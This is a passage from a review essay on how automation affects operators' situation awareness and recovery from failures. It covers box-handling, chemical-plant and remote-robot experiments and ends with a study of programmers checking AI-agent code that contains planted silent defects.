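While the automation worked, students benefited most when a computer helped carry out their choices. When the automation failed, those who had still been doing part of that work themselves recovered better. Students took longer to regain control, and then handled fewer boxes, at the two levels of automation where they had queued boxes in advance for the computer to process (Batch Processing and Automated Decision Making). Kaber and Endsley think planning the queue kept students' minds on future boxes, so they paid less attention to the present, including the computer's failure.

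The result for Batch Processing is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the active-processing account. At that level, the student thought of every strategy and made every selection, so she was mentally active. If making decisions were enough to keep people ready, she should have recovered well.

Awareness didn't predict recovery either. Comprehension was the only aspect of awareness that differed reliably between levels of automation, and it was better when the computer made the selections or shared in making them. At Automated Decision Making, students understood the task comparatively well but recovered poorly. The researchers measured comprehension and recovery in separate trials, so they could compare levels of automation but not what a particular student knew when the automation failed. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the idea that raising awareness reliably improves recovery.

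The comprehension result also conflicts with the car experiment, where people understood least under full automation. In this study, they understood more under full automation than under manual control. Workload may explain the difference. The boxes kept moving while students decided what to do, and Kaber and Endsley suggest that students with more work had less time to perceive them. Workload was lower when the computer handled selection, which would have left more time to take in the whole screen. Having to act on information may encourage people to think about it only when they have enough time.

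### When helping to think of options gets in the way

Endsley and Kaber report that performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer shared the work of generating options than when either did it alone, even though sharing seems like a good way to keep people involved. Kaber and Endsley suggest that sharing may have overloaded the students. A student who shares the work has to consider the computer's suggestions as well as her own, with limited time to deal with the boxes.

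How much harm this did depends on the measure of performance. Students handled fewer boxes when they planned jointly with the computer than when they did all the planning themselves at levels 2 and 3. But the fewest boxes reached the center at levels 7 and 8, and level 8 involved joint planning. Whether to recommend joint planning therefore depends on whether letting a box reach the center is worse than handling fewer boxes. It could well be worse for an operator whose main duty is to prevent accidents.

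The experiment was also small for the number of levels it compared. Thirty students completed two failure trials each, for a total of 60, or six per level if the researchers divided them equally. An experiment of that size could detect large differences but easily miss smaller ones. The levels didn't reliably differ in perception or in anticipation of what comes next, but this is weak evidence that automation left either unaffected.

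Kaber's thesis, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, tested five of the ten levels with another 30 people, who also had to watch a gauge. He also varied how much of the session they spent with automation, from none to all. The level of automation affected performance and situation awareness. The time spent under automation had little effect on either, but it did affect workload and how well people watched the gauge. So giving operators regular turns at manual control might ease their workload without improving their awareness much.

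Batch Processing again gave the best overall performance on the main task. An organization that chose its automation by how well people performed when it worked would have a good reason to pick Batch Processing, even though it was one of the two levels with the worst recovery in the earlier experiment.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns that indiscriminate automation can harm overall performance if it doesn't meaningfully reduce the operator's workload, or only makes it more diffuse. The group that ran the car and box experiments also studied levels of automation with a remotely operated robot.

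According to the National Academies, some critics argue that the idea of levels of automation treats people and machines as interchangeable and fixes who does what. Kaber and Endsley have replied that levels make the word "semi-autonomous" precise and can change during a task. The box experiment partly supports both sides. Specifying who does what was useful, because implementation and selection had such different effects. But the numbers from 1 to 10 don't form a scale of involvement that predicts recovery, since the researchers singled out levels 3 and 8 for poor recovery, not level 10.

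### Faults in a simulated chemical plant

A study from the Idaho National Laboratory is a useful check because it used a slower task and gave people much more practice. In *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015), participants ran a simulated plant that mixed an invented chemical with hot water for two customers. They had to keep seven quantities within range, including tank levels, water temperature and the concentration of each mixture.

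An earlier experiment at the laboratory, with 101 psychology students, had been inconclusive. The students had about an hour with the simulation, and many lost control of the plant and never regained it. For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 16 laboratory employees, four of whom had experience in process control. Each employee spent about ten hours on the study and had to run the plant for ten minutes without a safety shutdown before the scored trials began.

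All 16 people used four modes. In the manual mode, they set every pump, valve and heater themselves. In the intermediate mode, when something was about to go out of range, a prompt appeared with a proposed solution and an estimate of the time left. Operators could confirm the solution, dismiss it or make their own adjustments. In the adaptable mode, they could hand over parts of the plant to the computer, as long as they had also handed over the parts upstream. In the automatic mode, the computer ran everything, but operators could override any pump or valve.

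Each 20-minute run had two faults. In some cases, the automation failed and the operator had to override it. In others, a pump gradually lost flow with no explicit warning, although the effects showed up in the tanks. The table gives the average number of seconds per minute that at least one quantity was out of range.

| Mode | Ordinary minute | First minute after a planned change in production | First minute after a fault |
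|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Adaptable | 0.8 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

The more the computer did, the better the plant ran in ordinary minutes and the worse it ran after a fault. In the manual mode, the plant ran about as well in the minute after a fault as in an ordinary minute. However, this comparison overstates how well the manual operators handled faults, because the researchers introduced faults only when everything was in range, while in an ordinary minute something might already have been wrong.

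The fault also required more work in the automatic mode, because operators had to take over the failing pump from the computer before they could adjust its flow, whereas those already controlling it could adjust the flow straight away. Switching a pump to manual took just a right click and a menu selection, so it probably accounts for only a small part of the 11-second gap. Operators presumably spent the rest of that time noticing the fault and working out what to do.

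Based on these averages, with one fault every ten minutes, something would be out of range for about 59 seconds in the manual mode and about 19 seconds in the automatic mode. This estimate leaves out planned changes and any effects of a fault beyond its first minute. The figures therefore don't show that the plant should have run manually. Automation would look worse if one long excursion did more damage than several short ones, as it might in a real reactor. The choice of mode depends on how often faults occur and how much harm each one does, as well as on how quickly people recover.

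Safety shutdowns are a more direct measure of serious harm. They occurred after about 6 percent of faults in the manual and intermediate modes, 11 percent in the adaptable mode and 13 percent in the automatic mode. But one participant had 23 shutdowns in 29 trials, which must be about half of all the shutdowns after faults. If that person happened to have more trouble with the automatic mode, the difference between modes could largely reflect one person's results.

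Recovery times also varied widely between people, from an average of 2 seconds for the best participant to 35 for the worst. Everyone used every mode, so these differences don't bias the comparison between modes as they would with separate groups. But Le Blanc and colleagues give averages without significance tests, and the gap of about a second between the manual and intermediate modes could easily be noise. Recovery improved considerably with practice, from 15.1 seconds on the first day of scored trials to 8.1 on the fourth.

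### Did the Idaho operators know less?

The freeze probes used by Le Blanc and colleagues hardly support their conclusion that more automation led to poorer situation awareness. One question asked which of the seven quantities were out of range, and people in the manual mode scored lowest, at 6.83 out of 7, compared with 6.94 or 6.95 in the other modes. The researchers point out that this question was easier when the plant was running smoothly, because the answer was usually "none".

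Participants also answered a question about what had happened in the past three minutes, such as a malfunction or a change in production. On this question they did score higher in manual mode, but only by 5.81 to 5.73 out of 6. The average score rose by more than twice that difference over the four days.

When nearly everyone answers almost perfectly, a test can't distinguish people who understand the plant well from those who understand it adequately. These questions also dealt mostly with what was happening or had happened, and rarely with what it meant. In the car experiment, automation impaired comprehension but not perception. The operators in Idaho may have lost some comprehension that the probes didn't measure, or they may have understood the plant equally well in every mode and been slower for other reasons. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that control affects recovery,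 but little that awareness is the reason.

The task was also far simpler than running a real plant, and most of the participants had never operated one. In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning raise this objection to research on levels of automation in general. They point out that only four of the 18 studies in one review included anyone other than students, and one of those four used military personnel on tasks outside their expertise. They argue that such studies can't support conclusions about complex work. That seems too strong for the broad finding that people are slower to take over a task they haven't been doing, which is unlikely to be true only of students. But the objection is a fair warning about details such as which intermediate level of automation is best, because results on those details differ even among these simple tasks.

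The National Academies are also cautious about intermediate levels of automation, concluding that they improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem.

### From control back to interaction

These experiments varied how much people controlled the system. They support the idea that people understand information better, or stay more ready to act, when they have to use it. But none of the experiments included a group that used the information without controlling the system, for example by answering questions about a display.

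Consenting to a computer's decision comes closest, because the operator only has to respond. The operator still has limited control, since a refusal changes what the system does. Consent may not involve much thought, because an operator can approve a route without comparing it with any other. Kaber and Endsley classify people who accept or reject a computer's actions as "passive information processors", even though they have to respond every time.

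The intermediate mode in Idaho seems more encouraging, because operators who confirmed or dismissed prompts recovered almost as quickly as those in the manual mode. But the prompts also showed which quantity was likely to go out of range soonest, which operators in the other modes had to work out for themselves. The benefit could have come from that information, from having to respond to the prompts, or from the adjustments operators could still make by hand.

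An experiment could separate the effect of making decisions from that of controlling the car by having participants choose a route before each turn while the car follows the expert system's choice regardless. If they recovered from a breakdown as well as the manual group, making the decision would be enough to produce the benefit. If they did no better than people who only watched, the benefit would depend on controlling the car, or at least on believing that the choice mattered.

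The box experiment gives some reason to expect mixed results from asking operators questions, because recovery in that experiment depended on taking part in implementation, which answering questions doesn't involve. The air traffic study is consistent with this. Supervisors who answered regular questions about the task had lower peaks in workload after a failure but controlled the traffic no better. Questions might keep an operator informed and limit the rise in her workload when she takes over, but she may still need practice at the controls to perform well.

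The car experiment also suggests asking operators questions that require comparison, such as which of two routes would be faster if a bridge closed. Participants who watched seemed to skip such comparisons. They had no trouble perceiving the facts, so asking them to read off a distance or name a road would exercise an ability they still had. The box experiment suggests asking comparison questions when the operator has time to spare, because they take longer to answer and could overload her at busy moments.

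### Failures that nobody announces

People in the car experiment had to manage without the expert system once it stopped working, like the pilots whose moving maps went off. The experiment measured their recovery by how quickly they made decisions.

An expert system that gives wrong advice is still running and recommending a route. An operator who accepts a bad recommendation may decide very quickly, so decision time would make her look well prepared, while a better operator might take longer because she stops to check. We therefore can't infer from the recovery results how often people would reject bad advice, which the second Mars experiment measured.

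Comprehension could help an operator both take over and reject bad advice. Recent practice at the controls would help mainly after a breakdown, because it doesn't help her recognize bad advice.

The failing pumps in Idaho fall between these cases. Operators got no explicit warning and had to notice that a tank was drifting, but the tank displays were correct and an alarm marked any quantity that went out of range. Le Blanc and colleagues report one average for both kinds of fault, so their results don't show whether hands-on control helped operators notice the silent faults sooner or only helped them respond once they knew.

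Kaber and Endsley's other aviation example shows how much that difference can matter. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed on takeoff from Detroit, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats correctly, and the system that should have warned them failed. They were flying the aircraft themselves, so more manual control would hardly have helped. Because the warning system would also have been silent if the flaps had been set correctly, the crew could have discovered the error only by checking the flaps directly.

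## Robots operated at a distance

The crew in Detroit could have found the error by checking the flaps directly, but the operator of a remote robot can't go and look. She usually has only the robot's camera images, map and status messages, so she has to notice an error in one of them by comparing it with the others.

Remotely operated robots already deliver goods on campuses and in hospitals, and search for missing people. According to Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, one operator often supervises several robots through camera feeds shown side by side on one screen. Some operators watch continuously, while others wait for an alert. An operator who waits relies on the robot to detect its own problems, and may know almost nothing about the scene when an alert comes.

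Zhou and colleagues predict where an operator will look from how much something stands out, how likely she thinks it is to show an event, how valuable looking is, and how much effort it takes. For the operator in the damaged building, the camera picture rates low on the first two because it is small and has so far shown little that wasn't on the floor plan.

Operators can give wrong answers when a robot sends them a question about what a picture shows. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case from January 2026 in Austin, Texas. A driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"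 The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hitting anyone.

The NTSB had not yet determined the cause. The scene may have looked normal because four other vehicles had passed the bus before the agent replied, or the agent may have had a poor view or answered too quickly. The car had correctly stopped, and the agent's answer set it moving again, so the agent was controlling the car as well as interacting with world-state information. An experimenter can check an operator's answers against the simulator's record, but a robot that asks for help usually has no such record.

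### More or less control of the robot

In *Design of Automation for Telerobots* (2000), Kaber, Onal and Endsley tested how much of a telerobot's work to automate. A telerobot is a robot that a person controls from a distance, and participants in this study operated a simulated one that handled nuclear materials. The researchers compared participants' situation awareness, workload and performance across several levels of automation, both in normal operation and when the automation failed.

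During normal operation, people performed better and reported less workload when the robot did more of the work. With less automation, they knew more about some of the system's functions and controlled the robot better during failures. The same trade-off in performance later appeared in the simulated chemical plant in Idaho.

As in the car experiment, people with less automation had also practiced more, which alone could explain why they recovered better. This experiment also varied control, so it can't isolate the effect of interaction.

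Giving operators more control does not guarantee that they will notice what is in front of the robot. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021), participants operated a robot in a home, and in the more complex task the researchers left an object in the robot's path that could have made someone fall. Nine of 20 participants noticed it at the high level of automation and 8 of 20 at the low level, where they did more of the driving, so more than half missed it at each level. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. Steering a robot takes attention, and an operator busy getting it through a doorway may see the object only as something to avoid, or not see it at all.

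Participants could choose to switch to the lower level, and did so when, for example, the robot got stuck between obstacles or they weren't sure what it was doing. The researchers needed a rule for scoring people who took over only to look around and turn the robot, which suggests that some participants wanted control mainly to get information.

### When software chooses the path or takes the pictures

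A remote operator who drives a robot also decides what its camera shows. Michael Lewis of the University of Pittsburgh and Katia Sycara of Carnegie Mellon University tried to find out which parts of this work a computer could take over. Their 2011 paper, *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*, reviews a series of simulated search-and-rescue experiments in which people looked for victims in a building full of rooms and debris.

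The operator saw small pictures from all the robots' cameras and could enlarge one of them. The robots scanned the building with lasers, gradually building up a map. To mark the location of a victim she had spotted, the operator had to find the robot on the map, work out which way it and its camera were facing, and match features in the picture to the map. Lewis and Sycara used the accuracy of these marks as their main sign of situation awareness, since an operator who doesn't know where a robot is or which way it is facing can't mark a victim accurately.

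In one experiment, 45 people each controlled 4, 8 and then 12 robots. Fifteen explored and searched for victims, 15 only explored, and 15 only searched while the robots followed a route taken from one of the explorers. The people who only searched could still turn the cameras and pause the robots. They found more victims than the people who did both tasks, reported less workload and marked the victims more accurately (*p* < 0.0001).

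A second experiment used 60 pairs of operators, each pair with 24 robots. Half the pairs planned the robots' paths themselves, and the other half left this to software. The robots covered about the same area either way, but the pairs with the software found more victims and again marked them more accurately.

So taking route planning away from operators seems to have improved their awareness, the opposite of what the out-of-the-loop problem would suggest. The timings were mixed, since pairs with the software marked victims sooner after they appeared on camera but took longer to place the mark once they had selected the robot that could see the victim. Lewis and Sycara think that people who planned routes had been watching the map and already knew where each robot was, while people freed from planning spent more time on the camera pictures and noticed victims sooner. If so, automation changed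 which facts people knew, and a single awareness score would have hidden this.

As Lewis and Sycara acknowledge, the accuracy may also have a simpler explanation. People with less to do could take more care over each mark, which would have made them more accurate even if they had known less about the robots' positions beforehand.

The researchers got a different result when they automated the gathering of images. Operators still chose where the robots went, but they had no live video. At the end of each leg of its route, a robot turned its camera and combined the pictures into a panorama, which the software stored as an icon on the map. Operators could open the panorama and look around whenever they had time. The researchers hoped this would let operators search more thoroughly and with less effort, since they would not miss a victim who appeared on one camera while they were watching another.

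In the first test, with teams of four robots, people placed fewer marks within 1.5 meters (*p* = 0.01) and within 2 meters (*p* = 0.006) of a victim when they used panoramas than when they used live video. A lower count could mean that people never saw some victims or that they marked them too far away, so these counts alone don't establish that people located victims less accurately.

A follow-up with 4, 8 and 12 robots is more informative. When victims had to be marked within 2 meters of their true location, the counts were very similar for panoramas and live video. With a 1.5-meter limit, the count was substantially lower for panoramas. Panorama users had apparently seen the victims but marked more of them slightly in the wrong place. This comparison also has a weakness, because the live-video results came from people tested on a different occasion, in the earlier experiment.

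Across the first test, two in five of the victims that people marked to within 2 meters were more than 0.75 meters from their marks. An error of that size might matter to a rescuer digging through rubble.

### What the operator no longer knows

Suppose the operator drives the robot into a storeroom in the damaged building and turns its camera to the left. She knows the picture shows the left side of the storeroom because she has just pointed the camera there. If she opens a stored panorama instead, she sees the same shelves and boxes but has to work out from an icon where the robot was and which way each part of the picture faces.

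An operator working from panoramas is also less free to follow up on what she sees. With live video, she can drive toward a dark shape to see whether it is a shelf or a shadow. Lewis and Sycara suggest that this alone could explain their result, because people with live video could move closer to a victim and judge the distance better. A full turn of the camera also took time, so operators with panoramas often asked for a narrower picture and couldn't later look in a direction the camera had never faced.

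A stored picture can also go out of date. If the shelf falls after the robot has photographed the corridor, the panorama will still show a clear way out. Outdated pictures can't have affected the Pittsburgh results if the victims stayed where they were, but they would matter in a real building.

These losses could require different remedies. If operators do worse because they don't know where a picture was taken, a designer could have them mark the camera's position and direction on the map before they open each panorama, so that they interact with the information without controlling the robot. If they do worse because they can't go closer, marking the map wouldn't help and they would need to drive the robot again. The Pittsburgh experiments can't separate these two causes, because the panoramas took away the live video, the choice of where to point the camera and the chance to approach all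 at once.

### Awareness in people who only watch a recording

Researchers often test displays by showing people a video of a robot at work, because this is cheap and can be done online. Mott, Reardon and colleagues ran such a study in *You Have Time to Explore Over Here!* (2021) because the pandemic kept participants out of the laboratory, and they came to doubt the method.

The researchers tested augmented reality, which draws graphics over a person's view of the world. In their simulation, a person searched buildings for victims and filing cabinets and had to reach a meeting line before time ran out. A robot scouted ahead. Colored bars in the person's view showed the time left in the task, the time needed to search each building and the time needed to deal with each object. The researchers switched each of the three bars on or off to make eight versions of the video, all of which showed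 the meeting line.

Each of the 218 participants watched one video of a search rather than doing the search themselves. The video stopped before the task was over, and participants then answered six questions modeled on a freeze probe. Two tested perception, two comprehension and two anticipation. For example, participants had to say where the searcher was when the video stopped and how many seconds the searcher would need to get back to the line.

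None of the bars clearly helped. The researchers reported Bayes factors, which compare how likely the results are with and without an effect. For the bar that showed time left in the task, the Bayes factor for overall awareness was 0.18, so the results were more than five times as likely if the bar had no effect. For the bar above each object, it was 0.67, which is inconclusive, and any real effect would probably have been harmful.

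Mott and colleagues blame the passive task. Their participants "merely watched a video", made no decisions and had no need to know where the searcher was, so many of them probably never developed any situation awareness that a display could improve. They conclude that the results shouldn't be used to judge how useful the bars are to people who do the search themselves.

That may well be right, but they had no group of active searchers to compare with the spectators, so the bars could simply be unhelpful. The result may also be due to the questions, because only the two about anticipation dealt with time, which the bars displayed. The rest asked about places, routes and the number of objects searched, and a bar might have drawn attention away from those. Still, the bar for the whole task showed no sign of helping with the two questions about time either (Bayes factor 0.19).

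If Mott and colleagues are right, online studies with spectators can miss the benefits of a good display. Such studies can also exaggerate the benefits of interaction. If everyone watches the same recording and only half answer questions during it, that half may learn more because the questions give them their only reason to pay attention. An operator responsible for a robot already has a reason, so the same questions might add little for her. A fair test has to compare interaction with observation among people who have a job to do.

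The air traffic controllers who watched recorded traffic may have been slow to find facts partly because they had nothing to decide. The Mars experiments are less open to this objection because each participant had to decide whether to land.

The problem also affects research on where operators look. Zhou and colleagues built software that records people's eye movements while they watch videos of two robots, then prompts them to explain why they looked from one robot to the other. They want to use the answers to adapt robots' behavior to each operator. But people watching a video can follow whichever robot is more interesting, whereas an operator who has to step in when a robot gets stuck may keep checking the one most likely to need help.

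### Deciding when to step in

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a robot as it explored four simulated tunnels. The robot's movements were a recording, so everyone saw the same thing, but participants could still step in at any moment by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. That ended the trial, and the researchers later continued the simulation to see how much more of the tunnels the robot would have explored.

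Each tunnel contained a planned failure. In one, for instance, the robot got stuck in a narrow passage, and in another it struggled with a slope and then stopped near an obstacle. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 people with some experience of robots and the 5 with a lot. The more experienced people tended to wait to see whether the robot would free itself.

Operators who noticed that the robot was in trouble didn't always know how to help it. In the first tunnel, novices and intermediate operators sent the robot into a narrow tunnel it couldn't easily get through, while experts pointed it away from places where it would fail. In Endsley's terms, many of the less experienced operators had perceived the problem without fully understanding it.

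The robot did not cover significantly more ground after novices intervened than when it was left alone (*p* = 0.13). Yet the novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as the experts' 6.8, while the intermediate group averaged 4.2. Eight of the 27 participants gave no rating, so these averages are rough, but the pattern resembles the overconfidence of the pilots with moving maps.

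The design probably made the novices look worse than they would in practice. Each person had one intervention per tunnel, so a novice who stepped in early had none left for the main failure. A real operator could have placed another waypoint a minute later. The comparison with the robot alone is also weak, because the degrees of freedom in the analysis imply only one unaided run in each tunnel. Judging by the same figures, Jiang and colleagues appear to have treated each person's four interventions as though they came from four people, which would make the differences between groups look more certain than they are.

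The third tunnel is the most interesting for automation errors. The robot didn't get stuck until late in the mission, but it mistakenly turned into a long tunnel it had already explored when a shorter, unexplored one was open. Few participants noticed and corrected this, and the robot did better there without human help. An operator can easily spot a stationary robot, but has to compare a moving robot's route with the map of where it has been to see that it has chosen badly.

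Most participants, especially the novices, said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. Asking would work in the narrow passage, where the robot could detect that it had stopped moving. In the third tunnel, the robot would ask only if it could detect that it was wasting time, and a robot able to detect that might not need help.

Jiang and colleagues compared people with different backgrounds and didn't vary interaction or the display. They also didn't test awareness directly, so readers have to infer what participants knew from when they stepped in, where they sent the robot and how they explained their actions afterwards.

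### Reviewing a mission afterwards

Operators can also review a mission after it ends. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) had 66 people supervise two simulated self-driving vehicles on rough ground. When a vehicle met a serious hazard, it stopped and prompted the participant to drive it past. The vehicles were also meant to flag yellow cars along the way, but they sometimes flagged the wrong objects, and participants had to correct these errors. At the same time, participants counted people, bags and other things in a series of photographs.

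Participants completed two missions and, in between, reviewed selected moments from the first. One group saw the new "virtual spectator interface", a replay with colored outlines that showed the vehicle's status and the road's danger level, along with a record of the participant's own steering and braking. Another group watched a plain screen recording. The third group got only the experimenter's description of what they had done. The experimenter also explained to all three groups what they should have done.

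Despite its name, the interface was not interactive in the sense used here. Participants watched the replay while the experimenter talked and didn't have to answer or mark anything. The experiment therefore varied the form of the review and, to some extent, its content, since the colored outlines contained information that the plain recording lacked.

The researchers paused each mission five times for freeze probes and scored awareness out of 30. The average score rose from 22 to 24 between missions. Awareness improved by an average of 19 percent with the new interface, 9.7 percent with the recording and 20 percent with the spoken review (*p* = 0.64). Performance didn't differ significantly between the groups either. According to the abstract, however, the interface improved awareness more than the other reviews did.

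That claim seems to rest on the 28 people who scored below average in the first mission. Among them, awareness improved by 72 percent with the new interface, 42 percent with the spoken review and 22 percent with the recording, but even these differences weren't significant (*p* = 0.10). Percentages also exaggerate the progress of people who start low. A five-point gain is a 50 percent improvement for someone who starts at 10 points, but only 21 percent for someone who starts at 24.

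Every participant had some kind of review, so some or all of the general improvement could have come from practice, as Dallas and colleagues acknowledge. Their performance score combines the time people took to help the vehicles with the number of correct flagging decisions, so it doesn't show whether any kind of review made people better at catching a wrong flag.

### The same information on a phone and in glasses

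Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) avoided one of these problems in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* by giving both groups the same information. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot in a cluttered room set up like a disaster site. The robot went ahead to find places that needed attention, and the participant followed and did a short word puzzle at each. Half the participants used a map on a phone, and the other half wore augmented-reality glasses that drew the robot's path and their own route on the floor, with a small map in the corner. Both displays showed where the robot was and where it was going next.

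The participants weren't fully remote operators because they shared the room with the robot, but tables and stacked boxes often hid it from them. The researchers paused the task three times for freeze probes, each with three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings. The surroundings included a remote-controlled car that sped across the participant's path, an obstacle at head height and a person who walked in looking at a phone.

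The glasses helped people perceive facts about the robot, but not understand them or anticipate what it would do. The clearest difference came at the first pause, when 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. Qu and colleagues report a *p* value of 0.02 for this difference. Fisher's exact test gives about 0.05, and the question was one of three such questions, so the benefit is plausible but not firmly established. The glasses made no detectable difference to how well people perceived, understood or anticipated the robot's surroundings.

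Eye tracking suggests why.

| Where people looked | Share of fixation time with the phone | Share with the glasses |
|---|---|---|
| The map, on the phone or in the corner of the glasses | 64.7% | 35.0% |
| Graphics drawn over the room | None shown | 28.3% |
| The room itself | 29.4% | 29.8% |

People wearing the glasses spent much less time looking at the map, but they spent nearly all the time they saved looking at the graphics. They looked at the room no more than before, although designers sometimes hope that moving information off a screen will free people to watch their surroundings. A remote operator might have the same trouble with graphics drawn over a camera picture, because she could watch the robot's intended path and miss a shelf lying across it.

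The researchers also report that faster eye movements fully explain why people with glasses were better at locating the robot, but their data support only a partial explanation. Among the 28 people with usable eye-tracking data, the glasses' advantage on this question was about 43 percentage points, and faster eye movements accounted for only 14 of those. The remaining 29 points weren't statistically significant, but with so few people, that is weak evidence that glasses had no other effect.

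This experiment varied only the form of the display. Neither group had to do anything with the information beyond following the route. A researcher steered the robot along a fixed path, so it made no planned errors. The design is still a good model for testing interaction, because a researcher could hold the information constant in the same way and vary only whether people must respond to it.

### The combination that is missing

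No study of remote robots seems to have varied interaction, measured situation awareness and included robot errors all at once.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Measure of awareness | Planned robot errors or failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaber, Onal and Endsley | Levels of automation, and so control | Yes | Yes |
| Lewis and Sycara | Who planned paths, and how operators got images | Inferred from victim marks | No |
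| Mott and colleagues | Forms of display, with spectators | Questions after a video | No |
| Dallas and colleagues | Forms of review between missions | Freeze probes | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | Levels of expertise | None | Yes |
| Qu and colleagues | Forms of display | Freeze probes | No |

The study by Dallas and colleagues came closest to testing whether interaction helps. The vehicles flagged the wrong objects, participants were responsible for correcting these errors, and freeze probes measured situation awareness. The study could have tested interaction by having one group identify each object before the vehicle showed its answer, while another group saw the same picture for just as long without having to respond.

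Such an experiment would need more errors than theirs had. Each mission included only four flagging decisions, and the vehicles would have got some of those right. Suppose people who only looked caught 60 percent of the wrong flags, and people who identified each object first caught 80 percent. To detect that difference reliably, each group would have to face about 80 wrong flags. At two per person, each group would need 40 people, and the groups in the study averaged 22. The researchers could use fewer people if they made the vehicles wrong more often, but participants would then soon learn to check every flag, whether or not a question prompted them.

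## Checking and correcting what AI systems report

When the self-driving vehicles flagged the wrong objects, participants had to correct them. Some newer systems also use such corrections to improve a team's shared view of the scene. *Human-AI Handshaking* (2025), a Virginia Tech dissertation, proposes this for search and rescue, military and security work, where each person or machine sees only part of what is happening. In the exchange it calls the Human-AI Handshake, software detects objects in camera images, people give feedback on the detections, and the team works from the combined result.

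### How people take part in the shared picture

*Ajna* (Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh, 2025) describes a headset system from the same university that works in a similar way. The rescuers start in one room, where their augmented-reality headsets establish a common reference point. As the rescuers spread out, motion sensors track how far each has moved from that point.

When a rescuer sees something that might matter, she presses a button to run the detector on her camera view. The detector draws a box around each object it recognizes, with a label and a confidence figure. If she thinks the object is important, she taps the box in the air to send it to her teammates, who then see it through walls and floors. If the object moves, someone has to run the detector again.

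The rescuer can therefore stop a false detection from spreading by not sending it, but this procedure does not require her to look for a person the detector has missed.

*PerceptiSync* (2025) describes a related framework for vehicles, drones and camera networks, which also estimates how far to trust each source. Wilchek, Luther and Batarseh (2026), in *From Explainable AI to Human-Centered System Reliability*, give the basic formula:

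reliability = α / (α + β + γ)

Here α is the amount of evidence in a source's favor, β is the amount against it and γ is the amount that is unclear. Suppose other sources have confirmed six of a drone's reports, contradicted two and left two unclear. The drone's reliability is 6/10, or 0.6. One more contradiction would lower it to 6/11, or about 0.55.

Users choose how cautiously the score changes and how much past evidence it requires. They can also turn on a monitoring option that shows their own view, the information from the other source and the system's score. They can replace the score if it looks wrong, as a rescuer might when she knows that smoke is blocking the drone's camera.

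### Better pictures and better-informed people

Correcting a shared picture may make it more accurate, and the person who corrects it may also learn more about the scene. If the operator in the damaged building marks the fallen shelf on the robot's floor plan, the map improves for everyone, including colleagues who never saw the camera image. The map would improve even if she ended up knowing the corridor no better than a colleague who reads the corrected version.

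Most of the evidence concerns the accuracy of the system's picture of the situation. *PerceptiSync* reports an average Kendall's tau of 0.228, compared with 0.051 for trust frameworks that use only AI. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. If there were no ties, about 61 percent of pairs were in the same order in both rankings, compared with 53 percent. The agreement is better but still weak, and differences in how the frameworks calculate trust may have contributed to the improvement.

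A test of the headsets shows a simpler way for people to improve the team's information, which is to share detections. Three wearers stood 5, 10 and 15 yards from a chair. The nearest headset detected it from all six angles, with confidence between 43 and 70 percent, while the other two didn't detect it at all. Once the nearest wearer shared her best detection, all three could see the chair's location. The team then had more complete information, although the detector was no more accurate and nobody had corrected an error.

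Wilchek and colleagues also had five teams of three graduate students search an office building for a hiding person. Each team searched first with the headsets and then with a voice call instead. The average time was 4.89 minutes with the headsets and 5.61 without, and every team was faster with them. The order should have favored the search without headsets, because by then the students knew the building better. But technical trouble forced two teams to repeat the headset search after they had found the person, which may have shortened their headset times.

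Fourteen of the 15 students agreed that the object detection helped them be aware of the situation, but nobody tested what they knew. The experiment also compared having the shared locations with not having them, so it can't show whether people learned anything by choosing which detections to share.

Some students suggested that the headset should alert them when a teammate sent a detection, and one pointed out that teammates didn't learn of new finds. A shared picture can therefore be correct while some of the people who rely on it don't know about the latest detections.

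The findings on trust are harder to interpret. In a simulated search-and-rescue study that Wilchek and colleagues summarize, teams with moderate or trusting settings had higher trust scores and made faster, though not necessarily better, decisions than those with cautious settings. The settings helped determine the trust scores, so the calculation itself produced part of the difference in scores. Participants also chose their own settings, and those who preferred caution might have taken longer under any setting.

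None of these tests separates the two benefits of correction. Researchers could separate them by pairing each person who corrects the picture with someone who only watches the same picture change. Both would have the same information at the same time, so if the people who made corrections did better on a freeze probe, the advantage would come from correcting the picture.

### Code that passed its checks

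Programmers who use AI agents face a similar problem, because they are responsible for code they didn't write. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how well 36 people with at least basic Python skills checked an agent's work. Each participant completed six short tasks, and the agent wrote one function in each.

The researchers controlled whether the code was correct. It was correct in two of the six tasks, had an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail in two others, and had a silent defect that the checks did not catch in the remaining two. Participants had to get a passing result before they could move on. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality, and they could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

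Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39 percent.

| Task | Silent defect | What would reveal it | Fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds | A charge and an equal refund, which should total zero | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Merge class tags | Treated capital and small letters as different | The same tag written both ways | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
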